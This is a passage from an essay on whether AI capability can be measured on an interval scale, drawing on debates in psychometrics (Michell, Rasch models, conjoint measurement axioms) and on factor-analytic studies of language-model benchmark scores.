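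With four items there are 16 possible patterns, and 65 of the 120 pairs of patterns are comparable in this way. With ten items the share falls to 11%, and with twenty to 0.6%. Real answers are not spread evenly over the possible patterns, so actual test-takers are comparable more often than these figures suggest. Still, MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, and a stronger model would not be comparable with a weaker one if it missed a single question that the weaker one answered correctly.

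Psychometricians usually attribute such cases to error, such as a slip by the stronger test-taker or a lucky guess by the weaker one. Michell thinks this hypothesis is no more plausible in advance than the hypothesis that the abilities themselves are only partially ordered.

In later work Michell goes further and argues that patterns of right and wrong answers support order at most. Suppose that one person solves everything a second person solves plus a hard item, and the second solves everything a third solves plus an easier item. The first gap may consist of knowing a theorem and the second of knowing a word. Michell infers that the two gaps differ in kind, whereas the differences between levels of a quantity differ only in size. This does not seem to follow. One pair of sacks may differ by a rock and another pair by a bundle of feathers, yet both differences are in weight. His argument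 does establish that anyone comparing the gaps has to show that they have something like weight in common.

Repeated attempts provide more information than a single pattern because they let us estimate each test-taker's chance of success on each item. Michell (2008) explains that comparing two of these chances is informative only when the better test-taker has the harder item, because the result then depends on how the steps in ability compare with the steps in difficulty. If the better test-taker has the easier item, order alone predicts the result. The violation of double cancellation appeared in an informative comparison, between Model C on hard items and Model A on easy ones.

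### Is a fitted model already a test?

In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede that the charge applies to classical test theory, an older framework that defines a person's true score as the average over endless independent repetitions of a test. Nobody can run the repetitions, and the true score exists by definition, so the theory is largely untestable. They also agree with Michell's criticism of researchers who add up item scores and declare the total a measurement.

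Borsboom and Mellenbergh defend item response models, which include the Rasch model. The modeller supposes that a quantitative trait exists, works out what answers it would produce, and compares them with the data. Modellers regularly reject models that fit badly. Each comparison tests several assumptions together: that the trait is a quantity, that the answers depend on no other trait, and that the curve linking the trait to success has the right shape. A bad fit does not show which assumption is false. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that this is normal in science, since no hypothesis makes predictions without further assumptions, a claim philosophers call the Quine–Duhem thesis.

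Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answers by looking at what modellers do when a model fits badly. In six textbooks, he found that they questioned the number of traits or the properties of the items, but never the assumption that the trait is a quantity. Pierre Duhem, the physicist after whom the thesis is partly named, allowed that scientists who trust their other assumptions can test the remaining one. Michell complains that modellers never treat quantity as the one left to test. They also discard items that fit badly, so the fit of a finished test partly reflects this selection.

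A good fit is also weak evidence because a merely ordinal structure can produce one. Michell once built a set of attitude statements with only an ordinal structure, and people's responses fitted a strict item response model almost perfectly. In the probabilistic models, the spacing of the scores comes from the assumed distribution of random error, so removing all the error would leave only an order. *The Rasch Model and Conjoint Measurement Theory from the Perspective of Psychometrics* (Borsboom and Zand Scholten, 2008) accepts that fitting the Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint scale.

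Michell has the stronger argument here. A joint test can count against quantity only if someone is prepared to conclude from it that the trait is merely ordered. But Borsboom and Mellenbergh make a second argument that his reply doesn't answer. A trait can be a real quantity without combining additively with item difficulty. For example, a badly written item might lead the most intelligent test-takers to think of a more complicated answer than the one the examiner wanted, making it harder than another item for them but easier for everyone else. The results would then violate independence even if intelligence were a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that exactly parallel curves are improbable for any real set of items, since the slopes could differ by any amount and the curves are parallel only if the difference is zero. Passing the cancellation tests is therefore stronger evidence for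 quantity than failing them is against it.

### The cost of waiting, and the case of temperature

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma warned in 2012 that taking seriously the demand to carry out the scientific task first would require major changes in psychology and could slow current research substantially. *Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, reports this warning and replies that slower research may be worthwhile if it gives later measurement a better foundation.

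Whether the untested assumption of quantity matters depends on how the scores are used. A college that selects students by test score needs the score to predict how they will do, and Michell agrees that a test can predict without measuring anything. An employer likewise needs a prediction of which of two language models will make fewer mistakes in its accounts. Michell's demand for a test of quantity applies to research that compares the sizes of differences, such as a claim that one teaching method raises ability twice as much as another.

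The history of temperature suggests that even this research need not wait. Instrument makers built thermometers long before anyone had shown that temperature was a quantity. They marked the points at which ice melts and water boils, and divided the space between the marks evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, a water thermometer made this way reads about 26, because water expands much more per degree when it is hot than when it is cool. Above 4 °C the two put temperatures in the same order but space them differently. Below 4 °C water contracts as it warms, so even the order is wrong. Nobody could find out which liquid expanded evenly without already having a correct thermometer.

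Physicists escaped from this circle gradually. In the 1840s Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer whose readings agreed even when he varied its construction, and air thermometers did best. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and physicists could then use his definition to correct air thermometers. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process, in which imperfect instruments help scientists develop a theory that they then use to improve the instruments.

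If psychology can proceed in the same way, it can begin the instrumental task before finishing the scientific one. This is a good argument against requiring psychology to do Michell's two tasks in order, but it would still have to do the scientific task, as the physicists eventually did. Michell replies that temperature turned out to be a quantity, but other attributes that we experience as matters of degree may not. The analogy would be stronger if mental tests had a similar history, in which different tests spaced abilities differently and a theory explained why.

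Like the two thermometers, the ECI and METR's time horizon space the same progress differently, and we don't yet have a theory of capability to determine which one to correct.

### Trendler's objection

Günter Trendler doubts that psychologists could carry out the scientific task even if they tried. In 2009 he argued that they cannot manipulate psychological attributes, or shut out other influences, well enough to apply measurement theory. In *Measurement in Psychology*, a rejoinder to his critics, he calls this claim that psychological measurement is impossible the "Millean Quantity Objection."

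His standard is the control that physicists achieve in experiments. When Georg Ohm studied electric current in the 1820s, his first batteries gave an unsteady output. He replaced them with a thermocouple, which produces a steady current from a difference in temperature, so he could change the wire and nothing else. To build a standard sequence, a psychologist would need a similar way to change someone's motivation without affecting attention or mood, and a way to know that two people were equally able. Equal test scores do not show this, because people of different ability can get the same score.

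Trendler's "Conjoint measurement undone" (2019) added a second objection. Its abstract is reproduced in Andrew Gelman's blog post *Controversies in the Theory of Measurement in Mathematical Psychology* (2019). Physicists derive some quantities, such as density, from others that they can already measure. Trendler argues that conjoint measurement also depends on other quantities, although it seems not to because it starts from order alone. Without quantities that indicate them, nobody can determine the magnitudes of the attribute being measured. If so, conjoint measurement has no practical advantage. A contributor to an online discussion, *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement*, points out that psychologists would then be in difficulty, because nobody has made a compelling case that psychology has basic quantities comparable to length, time and mass. But the contributor disagrees that conjoint measurement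 is superfluous.

David Krantz, one of the developers of conjoint measurement, and the psychologist Thomas Wallsten replied that psychology already has interval scales, some obtained through conjoint measurement and others from statistical models of how often people choose one option over another. They shared Trendler's disappointment that conjoint measurement had affected research so little, but thought the original hopes had been unrealistic. Physicists were measuring successfully long before anyone wrote down the axioms. In their view, axioms are useful mainly because they make hidden assumptions explicit, and when a scale fails, the axiom that failed often shows why. Many of their examples come from perception and choice, where an experimenter can set the loudness of a tone or the size of a reward exactly. These examples are good evidence against the claim that psychologists can measure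 nothing, but they give less support to the measurement of intelligence.

Michell also defended conjoint measurement, although he and Trendler are both critics of psychometrics. In *Conjoint Measurement Underdone* (2019), he distinguishes a standard sequence, which people construct, from a series of equal magnitudes, which any quantity contains even if no one constructs it. Conjoint measurement theory presumes only the series. If researchers could not find four people whose abilities are equally spaced, ability might still have equal steps, and they could still test what those steps imply about the order of results. Markus and Borsboom (2012), in *The Cat Came Back*, had similarly objected that Trendler confuses what must be true for measurement with what someone must know. They add that his argument, if it worked, would also rule out qualitative claims about psychology.

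These replies show that lack of control is a practical obstacle, and a serious one where psychologists have little theory to guide their experiments, but it does not prove that measurement is impossible. A reader commenting on Gelman's post quotes Sijtsma: "Only the rigorous development of attribute theories can lead to meaningful measurement." Michell (2008) makes the same demand in more detail. Theories such as Jean Piaget's account of child development can explain why one item is harder than another, but no theory explains what would make an item require exactly twice as much ability.

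### The argument applied to language models

Only evidence can settle whether an attribute is a quantity, and this premise applies to language models too. A model's capability need not be a quantity just because the model consists of numbers and runs on hardware whose energy use can be measured. The nineteenth-century physicist Gustav Fechner was open to a similar argument for treating sensations as quantities, since he considered them another aspect of processes in the brain. Michell objects that even physical things have attributes that are not quantities. For example, the quality of a novel's plot may not be a quantity, even though its word count is.

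The argument applies to only some of the claims made in AI evaluation. Epoch AI assumes that capability is quantitative when it describes equal steps on its index as equally impressive. So does anyone who reads METR's factor of 1.9 as a fact about capability, and not only about an index. Ranking models on a leaderboard doesn't require this assumption, and neither does reporting that a model completed 60% of a set of tasks.

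It is harder to say whether AI evaluators as a group have skipped the scientific task. Michell based his claim about psychologists on decades of journals, textbooks and courses, and AI evaluation has no comparable record. But the claim does apply to the practice of fitting an index and reading the intervals off an assumed curve, which Lewis objects to in the ECI. A good fit would not make up for the missing test of quantity, for the reasons Michell gave Borsboom and Mellenbergh.

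Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains more broadly that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory and so produces results that nobody can compare. Perrier wants to combine the representational theory of Luce, Suppes and their colleagues with the mathematics of probability, the statistical methods of psychometrics, and metrology, the science of units and standards. One proposal is that anyone reporting a measurement should declare four things:

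- the systems being compared and the relations observed between them;
- the number system that represents them;
- the rule that assigns the numbers;
- the changes to the numbers that would leave their meaning intact.

For a capability index, the last item would require the developer to choose between an interval scale and an ordinal one. An interval scale would need evidence, and an ordinal scale would rule out saying that the pace of progress had doubled.

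Perrier briefly mentions conjoint measurement as a possible way to build scales where performance trades off against efficiency. Both are properties of the AI system, so this differs from applying conjoint measurement to a table of models and items. Perrier's remarks on order are more directly relevant to general capability. Perrier begins with the relation "at least as capable as" on a given task and notes that one system may surpass another on some tasks and trail it on others. A single scale of capability might then not exist, and evaluators might need a partial order or several dimensions. Perrier also suggests that if the relation proved transitive and consistent across repeated tests, one might prove that an ordinal or interval scale exists. Transitivity and consistency would support an ordinal scale at most. An interval scale would also require evidence about differences. Perrier runs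 none of the proposed tests, so the paper adds to the case for investigating the structure of capability but provides no evidence of what that structure is.

Michell's charge of pathology fits AI poorly, because it requires a field that ignores or disguises its assumption, and AI researchers openly dispute theirs. Lewis publicly challenges the ECI's intervals, and Perrier calls the choice of scale type for each attribute a major theoretical challenge. Developers and evaluators may have interests like those Michell found in psychology, since a number that rises steadily is useful to a company that sells models. But an evaluator could meet Michell's condition for exemption by stating in one sentence that equal steps on the index are an assumption nobody has yet confirmed.

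Trendler's objection is also weaker for language models than for people. An evaluator with access to a fixed version of a model can give it the same item a thousand times and change only one condition between runs, and the model will have no memory of earlier attempts. No psychologist can do this with a human test-taker. Perrier points to remaining difficulties, including that some systems change through further training and that outsiders can observe only the outputs of proprietary models. Repeated runs also show only how often a model succeeds on an item. They do not explain what makes the item hard, and Michell finds that part of the theory missing in psychology.

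## Tests of the axioms on human ability data

Michell complained that psychometricians had never seriously tested whether abilities are quantities. A few researchers have tried since the 1970s, and much of their effort has gone into dealing with random error in test data. The axioms of conjoint measurement describe an exact order and make no allowance for such error. Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, calls the axioms incompatible with test data, since people behave unreliably and samples are limited.

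Suppose that 55% of one group can solve an item and 50% of a less able group can. If we test 50 people from each group, the less able group will do better in more than a quarter of samples. With 1,000 people from each, this happens about 1% of the time. Even an ability with an additive structure would therefore produce a table with some violations, and a researcher has to judge whether there are too many to be due to chance.

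Because people remember items they have already seen, researchers cannot estimate a person's chance of solving an item from repeated attempts. They usually group people by total score instead and record what proportion of each group solved each item. Perline, Wright and Wainer point out in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that only the Rasch model fully justifies this grouping, because it is the only model in which the total score contains everything that a person's answers reveal about ability. Most tests of the axioms therefore start from a table of score groups that is strictly justified only if the Rasch model is true.

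### Counting violations

Perline and colleagues used the most direct method, checking double cancellation in every possible set of three rows and three columns from a table of proportions. The axiom predicts nothing when its two initial comparisons point in opposite directions, so they classed those cases as untestable. They then divided the number of violations by the number of testable cases.

One of their tables described 490 people released from American prisons. It recorded nine yes-or-no facts that the parole board used to predict who would complete parole, such as whether the person had recently held a job or had ever used opiates. The other table came from 1,094 Danish military recruits who took a 16-item intelligence test. Rasch had pooled the items into seven groups and then used these data as an example of his model working well.

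| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Rows × columns | 8 × 9 | 13 × 7 |
| Three-by-three subtables | 4,704 | 10,010 |
| Testable | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations | 690 | 625 |
| Violations as a share of testable cases | 24% | 11% |
| Violations as a share of all subtables | 15% | 6% |
| Misfit after the best rescaling | 27.1% | 9.5% |

For comparison, Perline and colleagues cite the loudness experiments of Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt, in which between 0.2% and 2.6% of testable cases broke the axiom. The last row gives the misfit that remains after a computer program rescales a table's values, preserving their order, to make the table as nearly additive as possible. The statistician Joseph Kruskal, who devised this measure, suggested in a related context that 20% was already poor.

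Michell argued in 1988 that the untestable cases should count in favour of the axiom, since an additive table can contain them. Counting them this way lowers the violation rates to 15% for the parole table and 6% for the Danish table. Among random tables whose values increase along every row and column, one in seven violates double cancellation. The parole table does no better than these random tables, while the Danish table does more than twice as well. This comparison is rough, because the subtables overlap and the parole table's values do not increase everywhere.

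The count of violations also lacks a baseline, because Perline and colleagues could not work out how many violations chance alone would produce in additive data. Some score groups had only 10 or 15 members. The Danish results are clearly closer to additive than the parole results, but the count does not establish whether either ability is a quantity.

In 1993 the psychologists Stankov and Cregan ran an experiment similar to the one on ability and motivation that Michell later described. People completed series of letters. The columns of the table were levels of demand on working memory, set by how many places in the series a person had to keep in mind, and the rows were levels of motivation, which the experimenters varied through the time available. Both completion times and the number of series solved supported the cancellation axioms. This design is better than a table of score groups because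 the experimenters controlled both factors. But the tables were only three by three, and tables that small can easily satisfy the axioms by chance. The statistical tests also didn't account for the order that the axioms impose.

### Comparing the data with tables that obey the axioms

Order-restricted inference replaces the count with a comparison of fit. It finds the table that makes the data most probable among all those that obey an axiom, then calculates how much worse that table fits the data than a table free to take any values. Karabatsos traces such methods to a 1985 paper by Iverson and Falmagne.

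Suppose that 44% of an abler group and 48% of a less able group solve an item, with 50 people in each group. Under the axiom, the abler group's true rate cannot be lower, so the best estimate is 46% for both. The data are only 1.08 times as probable if the true rates are 44% and 48% as they are if both are 46%, so this reversal is hardly evidence against the axiom. With 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the data would be about 3,000 times as probable, and the reversal would be very strong evidence against it.

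A whole table has many such restrictions at once, and in 2001 Karabatsos introduced a Bayesian method for handling them by simulation. Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016), in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, describe the steps:

1. Start with a random table of probabilities that obeys the axiom.
2. Choose a cell. The neighbouring cells set a lower and an upper limit for it, and the computer draws a new value between them.
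3. Keep the new value if it makes the observed answers more probable. If it makes them less probable, keep it only some of the time, and less often the worse it is.
4. Repeat for every cell, several thousand times.

The result is a large collection of tables that all obey the axiom, in which the tables that explain the data well appear most often. The researcher can then check whether each observed proportion lies within the range that 95% of these tables give for its cell. A test for order alone uses only the limits imposed by independence, and a test for quantity adds those imposed by double cancellation.

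According to Heene and colleagues, studies that used methods of this kind, including Karabatsos's own, found violations of the cancellation axioms in data that the Rasch model may fit. Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved Karabatsos's method and found that a test scale thought to satisfy the axioms under the old version failed under the new one. A journal article with the same title, Domingue (2014), applied the improved check to a reading test designed to support equal intervals. The software for the check, *ConjointChecks*, is free.

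These results depend on whether the checks work, and simulations by Heene and colleagues cast doubt on one of them. They first simulated tests of 30 items in which two separate abilities determined the answers, and Karabatsos's check for independence correctly rejected every data set. They then simulated answers from the Rasch model, with one ability and either 250 or 500 people. Expected proportions in the Rasch model obey independence, so a sound check should have passed nearly all of these data sets, but the check rejected all 200. With 500 people, only 7% of the observed proportions lay within their 95% ranges.

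Domingue's check failed in a different way when Heene and colleagues tried it on a selection of these data. It barely distinguished data with one ability from data with two, finding violations in an average of 27% and 28% of its comparisons, respectively. Domingue's own simulations had been more encouraging, and he suggested to Heene and colleagues that choosing the subtables at random, instead of using only adjacent rows and columns, would make the check more sensitive. A violation rate of about a quarter is also hard to interpret without knowing what rate to expect from additive data.

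A recent preprint, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, supplies this missing baseline. Its procedure simulates many data sets from a Rasch model, runs the check on each, and compares the real data's violation rate with the simulated rates. With 250 people, the procedure often missed violations built into the data, but with 1,000 it worked quite consistently. Samples of 1,000 are ordinary in educational testing, so psychologists could now repeat the older studies with a method that has known error rates.

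Double cancellation is also only one of the conditions that a large additive table must meet. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) introduced a single test for the whole series of cancellation conditions and applied it to simulated answers and a well-known set of survey data.

### Reading ability and the Lexile scale

Most of these studies used whatever items a test contained, but Andrew Kyngdon used items whose difficulty had been predicted by a theory of reading, the Lexile Framework. American schools use the framework to match readers with texts. It attributes differences in reading performance to vocabulary and verbal working memory, and it puts readers and texts on the same scale. In *One Fish, Two Fish*, Wright and Stenner compare this scale to a ruler marked in inches and state without qualification that it is an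 interval scale.

In *Plausible measurement analogies to some psychometric models of test performance*, Kyngdon (2010) used Karabatsos's method to test the cancellation axioms on a table with readers' total scores as rows and reading items as columns. The axioms held only after he reordered the columns, and the new order disagreed with the Lexile difficulties. Heene and colleagues, who include Kyngdon, take this to suggest that reading ability is a quantity but that the Lexile theory does not fully explain what makes a text hard.

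The axioms allow the columns to be rearranged, since they require only that some order of difficulty works. But choosing the order after seeing the data makes the axioms easier to satisfy, so the finding is better evidence against the Lexile theory than for the quantity hypothesis. Kyngdon concluded that the lack of theories about how people solve test items is the biggest obstacle to measuring cognitive abilities.

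### Does fitting a Rasch model test the axioms?

If the Rasch model is exactly true, independence, double cancellation and all the longer conditions hold, because taking log-odds makes the table additive while preserving the order of its entries. Davison, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, credit H. E. Brogden with showing in 1977 that the model's expected probabilities satisfy the axioms.

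Brogden also concluded that two popular extensions of the model do not satisfy the axioms. One adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. The other lets items differ in slope, meaning how sharply success rises with ability, so that the log-odds become a(θ − b), where a is the item's slope. Take an item with slope 1 and difficulty 0, and another with slope 2 and difficulty 0.5. A person of ability 0 has a 50% chance of solving the first and a 27% chance of solving the second. For a person of ability 2, the chances are 88% and 95%. The second item is harder than the first for the weaker person but easier for the stronger one, which violates independence.

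Perline and colleagues argue that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement that can handle noise, because its predictions are probabilities that ordinary statistics can test. They compared Rasch estimates with the values from the program that used only the order of the proportions. For the Danish recruits, the two sets of abilities correlated at 0.990 and the two sets of item values at 0.997. They also tested the theorem's conclusion that both factors share a unit. If the factors do share a unit, the multiplier that converts Rasch units into the program's units should be the same for people as for items. The multipliers were 0.93 and 0.92 for the Danish data, but 0.86 and 0.72 for the parole data.

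Fitting a model may even detect structure better than checking axioms one at a time. In *Axiomatic and Numerical Conjoint Measurement*, Emery and Barron (1979) generated artificial data from known rules for combining three factors, including sums and mixtures of sums and products. Fitting numerical models identified the true rule more reliably than testing the axioms directly, contrary to what Krantz and Tversky had expected.

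The parole data show that a good overall fit to the Rasch model is not enough to establish an interval scale. The model's overall index of misfit was 0.91, where 1 is the expected value and higher is worse, and eight of the nine items passed the same kind of check individually. But the data violated double cancellation in 24% of the testable cases, and six of the nine items failed a more specific test of whether each item kept the same difficulty at every level of ability. The two sets of ability estimates still correlated at 0.997, so the high correlation did not reveal these problems either.

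Heene and colleagues give another example, from attitude measurement. In 2007, Kyngdon and Richards found that the order of people's responses satisfied single cancellation but violated double cancellation, although a related item response model fitted the same data well. If that result is right, the attitude had an order but no additive structure, and the model's fit did not reveal this.

The Rasch model also assumes a specific curve, which the axioms do not require. Perline and colleagues note that a curve based on the normal distribution would be just as additive. A table could therefore satisfy every axiom and still fail a sufficiently precise Rasch test.

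So if the Rasch model is true, the table is additive, but a Rasch model can pass the usual fit statistics even when the table is not additive. Fitting one tests the axioms only if the statistics would have detected violations of cancellation. In the parole data, the test of stable difficulty detected them, but the overall index did not. It would be more informative to fit a series of increasingly strict models and see where the fit gets worse. Hartmann Scheiblechner's 1995 model requires only that success rises with ability and with the easiness of the item. *Additive Conjoint Isotonic Probabilistic Models (ADISOP)* (Scheiblechner, 1999) adds a cancellation axiom without specifying a curve, and the Rasch model adds the curve. A sharp worsening of fit when cancellation is added would count against additivity, whereas a worsening only when the curve is added would suggest that the curve is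 wrong.

Davison and colleagues have extended the model-fitting approach to several attributes at once. They give the example of a high-school student who planned to become an engineer but chose medicine after scoring higher in reading than in mathematics. Comparing the two scores makes sense only if they have the same unit and the same zero. The researchers' equal units model describes each answer using a general dimension and a more specific one, with constraints that make its expected answers satisfy the conjoint axioms across all the dimensions. They fitted it to a quality-of-life questionnaire and derived three dimensions in equal units.

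The equal units model makes explicit an assumption that people usually leave unstated when they compare scores on different attributes. It equates the units but not the zeros, so the student could not have used it to find out which of his abilities was greater. Because the researchers judge the axioms by the model's fit, a good fit leaves the same doubt as it does for the Rasch model.

### The Rasch paradox

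In 2008 Michell developed his earlier point, that the spacing of the scores comes from random error, into what he called the Rasch paradox. It starts from an older model by the sociologist Louis Guttman, which has no random error. In Guttman's model, a person solves an item whenever their ability exceeds its difficulty and otherwise fails. The results show only the order of abilities and difficulties, because changing the gaps between them without changing their order would leave every answer the same.

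The Rasch model adds random error to this. We can reduce the error by multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a number k and increasing k. The table below shows the chance of success for two people whose abilities are one and two units above an item's difficulty.

| k | One unit above | Two units above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.9999998% |

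If k is 1, a moderate sample would show that the second person is further above the item than the first. If k is 10, both would succeed every time in any feasible test, and nobody could tell a gap of one unit from a gap of two. All information about the intervals disappears as random error does. Michell finds this paradoxical because physicists reduce error to measure better, while in the Rasch model measurement would be impossible without error.

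Klaas Sijtsma denied in 2012 that there was any paradox. Heene and colleagues reply that he thought the paradox was about error in test data, when it is about the error that the model itself contains.

But a similar thing can happen with weight, which is undoubtedly a quantity. Suppose a pan balance can only tip left or right. In still air, it shows only the order of the weights. In a gusty wind, it sometimes tips toward the lighter object, but less often the greater the difference in weight, so the frequencies contain information about the sizes of the differences. Sheltering the balance removes this information, but the objects still have weights. The paradox therefore shows the limits of right-or-wrong answers as evidence and leaves open whether ability is a quantity.

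It also does not apply to all conjoint measurement. When the result of each trial is a matter of degree, as with Stankov and Cregan's completion times, less error makes the order of the cells clearer and the test of double cancellation stronger.

Heene and colleagues suggest that the paradox explains why simulated Rasch data failed their check for independence. This explanation is doubtful because even Guttman's error-free answers never reverse the order of two people or two items, and the check allowed ties. A fault in the check or in how they applied it is more likely.

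Michell's argument does leave a serious problem for anyone who takes intervals from a Rasch model. In the balance example, the frequencies show the sizes of the differences only if the wind is equally strong throughout. Similarly, if people make fewer careless slips on some items than on others, the same gap in ability will produce a larger difference in the odds of success on those items. Such unevenness might show up as violations of cancellation. But if the amount of error changed steadily along the whole scale, and in the same way for people and items, the table could stay additive even though the model's units varied in size. Distinguishing a wide gap from a small amount of error would then require evidence from outside the test, such as a theory of why people make errors.

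### What sixty years of testing support

Since Luce and Tukey's paper, the theory has been most useful in the study of decisions. Heene and colleagues note that it provided the formal proof for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. Few studies have tested it on mental abilities, and nearly all of them have a weakness that either side could use to dismiss the result: a tiny table, small groups, no baseline, or an unreliable check.

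Heene and colleagues consider three explanations for the violations. Cognitive abilities may not be quantities, ordinary tests may be too crude to reveal that they are, or psychologists may lack the theories needed to tell a real feature of an ability from an error. The existing data do not decide between them. The Danish recruits' results are the best evidence here that a well-made test can come near additivity, while Domingue's failed scale shows that a scale can appear to satisfy the axioms until someone checks more carefully. Neither comes close to the agreement that experimenters found for loudness. The evidence for an approximate order is better. In the Danish table, the seven groups of items had nearly the same order of difficulty at every score, with an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

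The unanswered question does not affect selection by rank, and it may matter little for some research. Domingue found in simulations that applying the Rasch model to unsuitable data compressed the estimates at low abilities but had only small effects on comparisons of schools and teaching methods. The question matters more for other uses, such as judging schools by their pupils' progress. Ballou (2008), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that such judgments usually assume that a ten-point gain represents the same amount of learning for a weak pupil as for a strong one. A school with many weak pupils could rise or fall in the ranking just because someone changed the scale.

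## Correlation studies: can models be ranked on one dimension?

An attribute can have equal steps only if it puts things in a single order. If general capability put models in a single order, a model that beats another at mathematics would also tend to beat it at law and programming. Researchers have mostly looked for such an order by correlating benchmark scores across models, a method that psychologists have applied to human tests since 1904.

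In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation coefficient r measures this tendency. It is 1 when the scores on two tests lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear trend, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. A set of tests has a positive manifold if every pair of tests correlates positively. Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general intelligence, which he called g. Psychologists have confirmed the pattern many times but still disagree about the explanation.

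Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers. Analysts first give every test the same spread, then report how much of the total variance this sum, the first principal component, accounts for. If all pairs among K tests correlate at r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With five tests, the first component explains 20% of the variance when the correlation r between every pair of tests is 0, 60% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 1. Even random numbers have a first component, so analysts often run a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random or shuffled scores and keeps only the components of the real data that are larger than chance would produce.

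Factor analysis assumes that each score is a common factor times a number called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For any four tests, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4, because both products contain the same four loadings. If the two products differ by more than chance would explain, one factor is not enough to account for the correlations.

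### One large factor, in samples of very different sizes

Most of this work on language models starts from a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. Kearns (2025) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form groups known from human psychology, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and quantitative knowledge, but no statistical model with those groups fitted the data acceptably. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but they had only 29 language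 models and their analysis fitted the data poorly.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten newer benchmarks, which cover science, programming and tool use. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a high loading on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that one dimension describes most of the differences between models on these benchmarks.

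Other tests might not fit the same dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic pattern-completion test of human reasoning. The scores hardly correlated with the models' average on general benchmarks (r = 0.09), though ten models are too few to establish much. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six domains of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after the analysis controlled for fluid reasoning. So the dominant factors in different sets of tests may be different attributes.

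In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor changes as models develop. The data cover 39 models from 2019 through 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Among these, the first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests. Krakauer then left out GPQA Diamond and analysed the remaining four benchmarks separately for each period.

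| Release period | Models | First component's share | Share that shuffled scores exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | too few models |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that developers have begun to specialise, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Shuffled scores for seven models exceed 64% one time in twenty, and would do so more often for four, so this result could easily occur if the benchmarks were unrelated. The newest models also score near the maximum on some of these benchmarks, and when scores are that close together, small chance differences can determine the ranking. A comparison on all five benchmarks is somewhat better evidence. It shows a fall from 92% to 77% between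 the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Parallel analysis found no reliable second component in any group large enough to test.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, such as knowledge gained at the expense of programming. But removing the component would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which forces the correlations between them to average about −0.25.

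### The effects of time and size

Children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age. Benchmark scores may correlate for a similar reason, since newer models are better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend from the scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Shared progress therefore inflates the correlations but does not explain all of them.

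Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, the general factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory.

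This conclusion is too strong. If making models larger improves them at everything, a real general capability would also track size, much as strength tracks muscle mass. Much of the agreement between tasks also remained after the effect of size was removed, with the average rank correlation falling only from 0.64 to 0.48. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two tests and ignores the gaps between their scores.) Kearns's model predicted unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

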